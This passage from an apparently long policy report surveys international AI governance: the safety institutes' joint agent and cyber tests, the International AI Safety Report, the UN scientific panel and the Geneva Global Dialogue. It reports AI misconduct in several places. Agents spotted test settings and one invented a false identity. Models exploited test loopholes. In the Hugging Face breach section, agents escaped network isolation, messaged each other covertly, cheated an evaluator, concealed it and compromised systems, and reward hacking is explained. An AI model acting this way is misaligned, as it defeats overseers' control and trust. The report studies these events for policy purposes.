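The tools only simulated these actions. Human annotators read each agent's reasoning, actions and final output, and marked the task as a pass or a fail. Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language, and Model B passed about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Even the highest of these rates was below the rate for the weakest category in the language test, although the two tests used different models and tasks.

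The pass rates are an imperfect measure of safety because an incompetent agent could score the same as an unsafe one. An agent failed a task with a hidden risk if it could not operate the tools, and failed either kind of harmless task if it refused outright. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Seah and colleagues suggested giving separate pass rates for different kinds of task and adding measures that distinguish unsafe behaviour from technical failure.

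If translators changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could also fail even when the model used it correctly. A simulated version of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rejected search commands that the real site accepts. Some agents detected that the setting was artificial. One invented an identity for a US social security application while describing the task as an exercise. Annotators also disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without first removing the person's name.

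There were so few tasks that a difference of two percentage points represents about three of them, and each model was run only once in each language. Two AI judges could not replace the human annotators because they disagreed with them on about 23% and 28% of tasks and were usually more lenient.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two other models 119 hacking puzzles and varied the settings. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Removing a single tool or changing the prompt had no significant effect either. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made one of the models perform worse. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI's summary names Model F, so the labels are probably swapped in one of the accounts. Faults in the test machines affected 13% to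 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

### New names and the first guidance

Several of these bodies have dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias and freedom of speech. On 3 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed his country's institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, several of which belong to the Network.

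The Network changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, as announced in the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits the members' earlier work, since all three joint tests were mainly about measurement methods. It probably also made the Network easier for the Trump administration to support.

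In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They had not settled:

- whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause real harm
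- what to prioritise when money and time are short
- which information to share
- how flexible a standard report form should be
- how to test a whole AI system, such as a customer service app, and not just the model inside it

Three institutes offered answers when the Network met in Seoul in July. France's institute advised evaluators to ask which decision a test will inform, start with quick tests, and run more thorough ones only if these find something, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute argued in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) for more work on whole systems because these are what people use. Canada's institute discussed sharing.

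The Network's first guidance came out the same month. It is meant for outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It covers automated tests, in which software scores the answers. The main steps in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) are roughly these:

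1. Decide why the test is necessary and define precisely what it should measure.
2. Choose an existing set of questions that measures this, is neither too easy nor too hard, and is unlikely to have been in the model's training data.
3. Divide the questions into separate groups. Use two to five questions to explore, typically 70–80% to adjust prompts and settings, and 20–30% only for the final score.
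4. Start with small trial runs. Record the model's version, every setting and the full output.
5. Check a sample of any AI judge's decisions against human ones, look for errors and cheating, and report any sign that the model recognised the test.

The third step prevents a common mistake. If testers reword a prompt until the model does well on 100 questions and then report its score on the same 100, that score partly reflects the rewording. The other steps also draw on problems that the joint tests exposed. Small trials and full records would have made Singapore's low mathematics score much easier to diagnose.

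The guidance does not cover in depth agents, attempts to break safeguards, how a model tends to behave, or whether AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. These areas are the most relevant to the risks from weapons and loss of control that ministers described in Seoul. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not help an evaluator decide whether a score is alarming. Members plan to work on agents next.

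### What to publish and what to withhold

Other scientists can check a result only if they know how the testers got it, as the Llama scores illustrate. Canada's institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should give readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. UK AISI argues for "maximum transparency", except for details such as jailbreak methods and the test questions on cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Publishing these could help attackers or spoil the tests.

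The exceptions are sensible, but they cover the abilities where independent checks matter most. Institutes could share sensitive material with each other and publish only a summary, much as the three institutes shared code and output in 2024, but the public would then have to take their word for the result. The Network has also held back less dangerous information. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested but did not say which scores belonged to which, and Seah and colleagues named no models. Anonymity may make it easier for institutes to test commercial products together, but it prevents customers from using the results to choose a safer product.

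The American government has moved further towards secrecy. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model tests while they carried out the order.

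Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. Budd (2026) accepted that the National Security Agency had valuable expertise, but argued that open findings help the whole field and that CAISI had publicly exposed security flaws in models from China's DeepSeek. He wanted CAISI to keep publishing "to the extent possible". His request seems to have had little effect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it in September.

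### How far the United States takes part

The American institute helped lead the Llama test but is missing from the lists of participants in the full reports on languages and agents. These lists slightly understate its role. The summary of the language test credits the United States with input and analysis on cybersecurity, and the agent testers used an American version of one set of hacking puzzles. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), whose headline gave a name the government did not adopt, reported that the institute had been left out of the Paris summit. The summit took place in the first weeks of the new administration, which may explain why the institute did so little in the language test.

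CAISI was active again by December 2025, when it hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST said it takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The July guidance draws heavily on a NIST draft, so the United States has had more influence on the Network's written advice than its absence from the lists suggests.

CAISI has also kept testing models with UK AISI. On 23 July 2026, six weeks after the reported pause, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active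 defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes did this assessment outside the Network, but unlike in the joint tests of 2025, they published results for a named model.

The American institute has become a less predictable partner. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that the government removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Khanna, 2026). Khanna also complained that the institute had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

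On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main government contact for testing. In November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Other members may find it harder to treat the center's findings as independent of politics.

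### Releases, standards and methods

The Network's joint tests had little chance of changing a release, because Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were already public when the institutes tested them. Outsiders cannot tell how the developers of the unnamed models responded.

Individual institutes working directly with companies have had a more visible effect on conduct than the Network has. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its deployment, according to UK AISI. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that the two institutes had reported. The assessment of Kimi K3 had no such visible effect. The institutes published it four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and Khanna's letter describes the model as released in late July.

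The Network has not set any binding standards either, and its voluntary guidance mostly builds on national work, especially NIST's. According to the guidance, an EU code of practice already goes further by requiring evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

The effect on methods is easier to see. After the Llama test, the institutes began agreeing on prompts in advance. After the language test, they added a second AI judge and kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid swaying the human annotators. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, cited the language report in a brief on multilingual testing for weapons and cyber risks, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. The citation suggests that the largest developers are paying attention to the Network's results, though it does not prove that any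 developer has changed its tests.

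## Shared scientific assessments: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The institutes' joint tests covered a handful of models and a few kinds of behaviour. A minister deciding on a law needs a broader assessment of what hundreds of studies show and where they conflict. Two groups of scientists now write such assessments for governments. One, led by Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which Bengio co-chairs. Both groups review existing research and run no tests of their own.

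### How an international assessment is made

The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, while governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes governments' line-by-line approval of these summaries as the IPCC's sharpest independence problem.

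Approval has a benefit, because a government that has accepted a sentence can't easily disown it later. But it also lets governments water down sentences they dislike, and it takes time. An IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years. If scientists had started one for AI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they would finish between late 2028 and late 2029. Both AI groups work without government approval and publish far more often:

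| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A leadership body that governments elect | Britain chose the chair, who leads an independent writing team; governments nominate advisers | The UN Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints it |
| What governments do | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve summaries | Their nominees comment on a draft | Question the co-chairs up to twice a year |
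| Who signs off | Governments, for the summaries | The chair | The panel |
| How often | Every six or seven years | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with briefs on urgent topics |

None of the three groups tells governments which policies to adopt. Their scientists may write, for example, that outside audits find flaws that companies miss, but not that a law should require audits. In practice, though, readers may well take a detailed description of one option as a hint to adopt it.

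### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the report after Bletchley, and staff at its AI Security Institute still provide operational support, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Bengio's team released an interim version in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* reports 100 contributing experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. Because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report, the team added short updates on new capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

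For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. More than 30 people wrote the text, and outside specialists checked the early drafts. A full draft then went to the advisers, to senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to accept. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the reviewers, so they could comment on an assessment of their own products. Their corrections are valuable because they know facts that outsiders don't, but the writers can't always check those corrections.

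Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society. Their most important findings in 2026 concerned how far the evidence had moved in a year:

- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes. Such a threefold rise in a year means doubling about every seven and a half months.
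- Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
- Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in real cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
- Models more often recognised that they were in a test and exploited loopholes in it.

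Asked at the New Delhi summit what had changed since 2025, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. They found no effect on overall employment so far, but they did find signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. They judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, which they defined as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

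The 2026 International AI Safety Report is narrower than its predecessor. It drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier, partly to complement the UN Panel. It dated quickly because it covers evidence published before December 2025. It cites at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and by July the UN Panel's figure for conversational AI was over a billion.

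The United States did not back the 2026 edition. The Department of Commerce's name appeared on the 2025 edition, but the 2026 list of countries that nominated advisers does not include the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The department did not respond to a request for an explanation, so it is unclear whether the government objected to the findings or to international reports in general.

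The refusal did little damage to the science, since researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write the text. The political damage was greater, because the report would have been more useful in negotiations if both the United States and China, which did nominate an adviser, had backed its account of the risks.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which gaps in AI safety knowledge scientists should fill first. Bengio was one of the organisers, and participants included researchers from leading American developers and Chinese universities. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May, builds on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

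The researchers sorted their priorities into three areas. Risk assessment means measuring what a system can do and how much harm it might cause. Development means building systems that do what their designers intend. Control means monitoring systems after release and being able to step in when something goes wrong. If an agent starts deleting a customer's files, for example, risk assessment should have shown that it could, development should have made it unlikely to, and control should let someone stop it after the first file.

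The Singapore Consensus also argues that rivals have reasons to share some of this research, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information. For example, a method for detecting when an agent has broken out of its test environment helps every developer and reveals little about how to build a better product. Scientists agreed on the text, but no government or company promised to fund the work or do a particular part of it. It is still one of the few documents on advanced AI that researchers from American companies and Chinese universities wrote together, and its section on control became more pressing a year later.

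### How the UN appointed its panel

World leaders promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024. The General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce a summary report each year and present it at a new meeting of governments on AI, and they may also write briefs on particular themes. The resolution limits both the panel and the meeting to non-military AI.

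More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel in an open call in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. After three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them. Under the resolution, he had to consider expertise, gender and geography, and could include no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. The final list had 19 women and 21 men.

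The consensus of August broke down on 12 February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. AP (2026) reported that she also objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

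The charge of overreach is weak because the panel cannot set rules or enforce standards, and its members include two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. The complaint about transparency is stronger because governments had to vote on the list of members as a whole, although the UN did publish its selection criteria. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

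The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April and more than 60 online meetings, the members published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the meeting of governments in Geneva.

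### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

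The panel's central point is what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need good evidence to regulate AI well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether AI agents make bank fraud easier. Researchers would need to collect police records, compare banks and rule out other causes, which might take two years. By then criminals would be using much better agents, and the study would describe systems no longer in use. Bengio and colleagues had used the same term in February but gave more weight to the opposite danger, that governments might act too early and entrench rules that don't work.

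The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that the evidence is poor because companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel also found that private companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025, and that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, while China had 15%. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the panel warned there are no guarantees that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

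The panel reported different effects on jobs in the United States and Denmark. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concluded that the effects of the same technology can depend on a country's institutions. A minister who read only the American study might miss this and expect the same losses at home.

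The panel also listed rules and voluntary schemes from companies, national governments and international bodies, and called the evidence that they work in practice "thin". This finding is important because the panel's readers are mostly governments that have just spent several years writing such texts. The panel plans a brief on the subject.

Guterres drew a political conclusion, which the scientists could not do. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said (UN News, 2026).

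### The breach of Hugging Face's systems

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, concerns the incident that led several companies to promise access to outside evaluators. OpenAI had been training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in environments that were supposed to keep them off the open internet. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*, OpenAI researchers revealed in August that agents in separate environments had been leaving each other messages and helping each other complete the tests since May, without staff noticing.

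The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises what the agents did between May and July. They got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. People at OpenAI set up the tests, but no human directed the individual steps.

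In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long warned could lead to a loss of control:

1. **A misaligned goal.** The agent pursues something its developers did not intend.
2. **The capability to pursue it.** The agent is good enough at hacking, planning or hiding its actions to succeed.
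3. **An environment that allows it.** The barriers around the agent are too weak to hold it.

All three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", he said. The conditions suggest different remedies. A less capable agent would have failed to get out, and better isolation would have contained even a capable one. But developers are competing to increase capability, and more capable agents need better isolation.

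The misaligned goal is the hardest to remove, because ordinary training can produce it. Developers reward an agent for scoring well, and the agent may learn to score well without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. For example, an agent rewarded when a program passes its tests might delete the tests that fail. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the scoring process itself, for instance by editing the file that records its scores. An agent can do either without feeling anything or wishing anyone harm.

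The panel concluded from the incident that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal their actions, and that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and it said that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. The panel also described neglected cybersecurity as the "default interpretation" of the incident, so OpenAI could have prevented much of the damage with ordinary precautions.

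Whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The UN Panel defines loss of control as when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The incident arguably met this definition briefly, since staff failed for weeks to notice what the agents were doing. It did not meet the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because people regained control. The incident therefore does not refute the February 2026 finding that AI systems could not yet cause such a loss, but it makes that finding less reassuring.

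The panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, but did not recommend any. It noted that failures can cross borders and that no one company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a strong argument for an incident channel, an agreed way for governments to warn each other of serious events involving AI systems.

The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by the evaluators at METR, rather than investigating the incident itself. METR had said explicitly that its review would be brief and would answer specific questions, not fully investigate root causes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reported that the panel released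 an unedited version so that world leaders arriving in New York that week could read it. The main events are well supported, but explanations of why the agents acted as they did are less certain.

### Misalignment or corporate misconduct

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the panel had blamed the model for a failure by OpenAI. In their view, the system did what the company had built it to do. It had a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so a harmful shortcut was the logical route. They wanted the panel to give more weight to legal liability, which already exists and doesn't depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

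They also objected to the panel's statement that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group, which the agents had called a "sacrifice". Tucker and colleagues replied that a model's written reasoning is only a plausible output given its training and the situation, not evidence of a motive. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* similarly criticizes the panel's preliminary report for defining AI as systems that learn from "experience" and leaving out the people who build them.

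In a partial reply, the panel stated in the brief that it used words such as "seek" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. It also discussed liability, but noted that courts would struggle to decide what counts as reasonable care and that some losses could be too large for one company to pay.

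The two explanations are more compatible than the critics suggest. An agent that takes a harmful shortcut because its training rewarded the result is very close to what researchers mean by a misaligned agent, and the company that trained it can still be responsible. The dispute matters more for remedies. If the main problem was carelessness, fines and lawsuits should make companies isolate their agents properly. If nobody yet knows how to train agents that reliably follow safety instructions, even a careful company could have a similar accident, and liability would mostly pay for the damage afterwards. The critics have a stronger case against the word "willingly", because the panel's disclaimer adds no support for that claim about motive.

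### Who appoints the scientists and who pays them

Countries disagreed over the UN Panel's independence from governments before it had published anything. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel, and richer countries firmly opposed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The richer countries largely won, but the resolution was vague and set no rules for how the panel should reach conclusions.

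After the preliminary report, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that states had appointed the members and that the reports are timed to a political calendar. They also complained that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. Its members declared "broad consensus" and added that nobody was expected to endorse every point, but readers can't tell who disagreed about what. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the critics were not opposed to having one.

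The UN replies that members promise not to take instructions from any government and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings. This is an advantage over the IPCC's procedure, because a government that dislikes a finding can complain to the co-chairs in the General Assembly but cannot delete it. But the reply doesn't address the criticism about disagreement. Publishing the working procedures that Britain asked for would help, as would stating how confident the members are in each finding.

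Possible financial influence is a harder problem. The panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The panel has not published the amounts. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests to the UN, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. Tucker and colleagues noted that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable public database of its experts' interests, while the IPCC keeps disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them. They wanted the UN Panel to publish its members' interests and set up a similar committee.

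Four days after the brief on Hugging Face came out, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's investigation.

A funding tie does not prove that anyone changed a finding. The panel's first brief was an embarrassing account of OpenAI's failures, which is evidence against the concern that it would go easy on companies its donors had supported. Funding could still create a subtler bias, because some people who fund AI companies also fund work on catastrophic risks, and scientists who depend on that money may come to see those risks as the most urgent. Tucker and colleagues had already asked why the preliminary report gave so much space to frontier AI and so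 little to the everyday harms of existing systems. They wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen its priorities, though they did not doubt its members' integrity. Since the panel criticises companies for deciding what to disclose, asking it to publish its members' interests is a modest request, and doing so would let readers judge for themselves.

### One chair and two reports

The UN justifies a second assessment by citing its wider membership and permanent mandate. Every member state, including the many that nominated no one to the International AI Safety Report, receives the panel's reports and can question its co-chairs. The panel also covers farming, schools and human rights, which the Safety Report mostly leaves out.

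In practice, the two assessments overlap in subject matter and personnel. The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to frontier risks to leave broader questions to the UN Panel, but the panel then devoted its first brief to a frontier risk, agents escaping human control. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the panel and were also senior advisers to the report's 2026 edition.

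The overlap helps because Bengio can prevent needless contradictions between the reports, and the panel, which wrote its first report in three months, could draw on a recent review. But it also means that the two reports don't independently confirm each other. For example, the UN Panel cited the International AI Safety Report for its statement that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, so a government that finds this warning in both has in effect read one group's judgement twice. Their agreement would be more convincing if the two groups had different chairs or published a list of the points on which they disagree.

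### Whether governments have used the assessments

No law seems to name either assessment as its basis. The closest connection is an indirect one in California. The governor's expert working group drew on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report in its own study of frontier AI, and that study helped shape the state's law on safety frameworks. But the working group also used many other sources, and California's legislators had been trying to regulate frontier AI since before that edition came out.

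The UN Panel has had less time. Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission discussed the September brief's lessons for human rights within two weeks, in *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026). The panel exists to serve readers like the commission, a public body in a country with no frontier developer, but the commentary is not binding. Twenty-one national leaders called for mandatory testing one day after the brief. Governments need longer than a day to agree on a text, so the incident itself is more likely to have influenced them than the panel's account of it.

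The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, before a meeting of governments in New York. The General Assembly may decide at a review during its following session whether to continue the panel's mandate.

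## Two forums for all states: the UN Global Dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The UN Panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every UN member. The General Assembly created both in the same resolution. Nine days after the Dialogue's first session ended in July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. China has invited all other countries to join.

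### Countries without a seat

Most governments had no part in the earlier AI bodies. In September 2024, an expert group appointed by António Guterres looked at seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS, traces the Dialogue back to this group's report. The Network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, has only one African member, Kenya.

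The Network's joint tests showed that a model can be less safe in one language than in another, but governments outside the Network have no say in whether the next test includes languages such as Amharic or Quechua.

Many governments also put access to AI ahead of its risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of the first Dialogue held six months of consultations beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity here means the computing power, data, skills and institutions a country needs to use, adapt and regulate AI for itself.

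The governments' ranking is easy to understand. Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Geneva meeting that AI diffusion had reached 27% in the global North and 15% in the South, and that the gap was growing. In a UN News interview that Global Issues republished, Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar said developing countries worry they may never catch up.

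Capacity and safety are also less opposed than they appear in the ranking. A government that wants to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic needs computers, trained staff and native speakers, all of which count as capacity.

### The two resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly had already taken up both concerns. On 21 March 2024 it adopted a resolution led by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted one led by China on capacity-building, with more than 140. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote.

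The American resolution says that people's rights apply throughout the life of an AI system, and asks states not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It also calls for help for developing countries. The Chinese resolution devotes more space to that help and calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, probably a reference to American limits on chip exports. Both resolutions are voluntary and do not cover military AI.

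The two governments could support each other's resolutions because neither text required them to give anything up. Even so, the American co-sponsorship shows that in 2024 the United States was willing to work on AI through the UN and support a Chinese initiative there. Its position changed after Donald Trump returned to office.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tammsaar and Egriselda López, El Salvador's UN ambassador, co-chaired it. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interpreted the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to move away from "the usual clique of Western nations". More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

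CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. By that count, about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Although the invitation was open, Richardson reported complaints from African representatives that high rates of visa refusal keep their experts out of global discussions.

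The programme had a plenary session on each of four themes:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic and technical effects
- closing the gaps between countries in access and capacity
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

Heads of delegation also made prepared statements. Companies, academics and civil society groups took part in the discussions, and a final session covered how the UN's work could fit with other bodies' work.

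In his opening speech, Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Tanner and colleagues reported that he also proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office, while several other countries sent ministers or presidents. She advocated widespread AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. According to Richardson, she also wanted governments to treat industry as a full partner, because companies often understand AI development better than governments do. That is true, but it is equally a reason for governments to ask companies to disclose more.

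Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's department for digital policy, spoke for the EU. The EU called for discussions based on "a credible, independent scientific baseline", so that countries can avoid a race to the bottom in pursuit of technical advances at any cost. It argued that safeguards, transparency and fundamental rights must accompany innovation. It also supported the UN Panel and presented its own risk-based law as a way to earn public trust.

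Tanner and colleagues summarised the American and European statements but none from China. They did report a Chinese initiative at the AI for Good summit, a separate UN event in Geneva that week. There, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. If foreign institutes respond, China could gain some of the technical cooperation it lacks because it is not a member of the Network.

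Richardson wrote that several leaders who spoke warned that companies were moving towards AI that improves itself, with less and less human control. They argued that only the UN has the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds. In her account, they did not identify those thresholds.

### What the meeting produced

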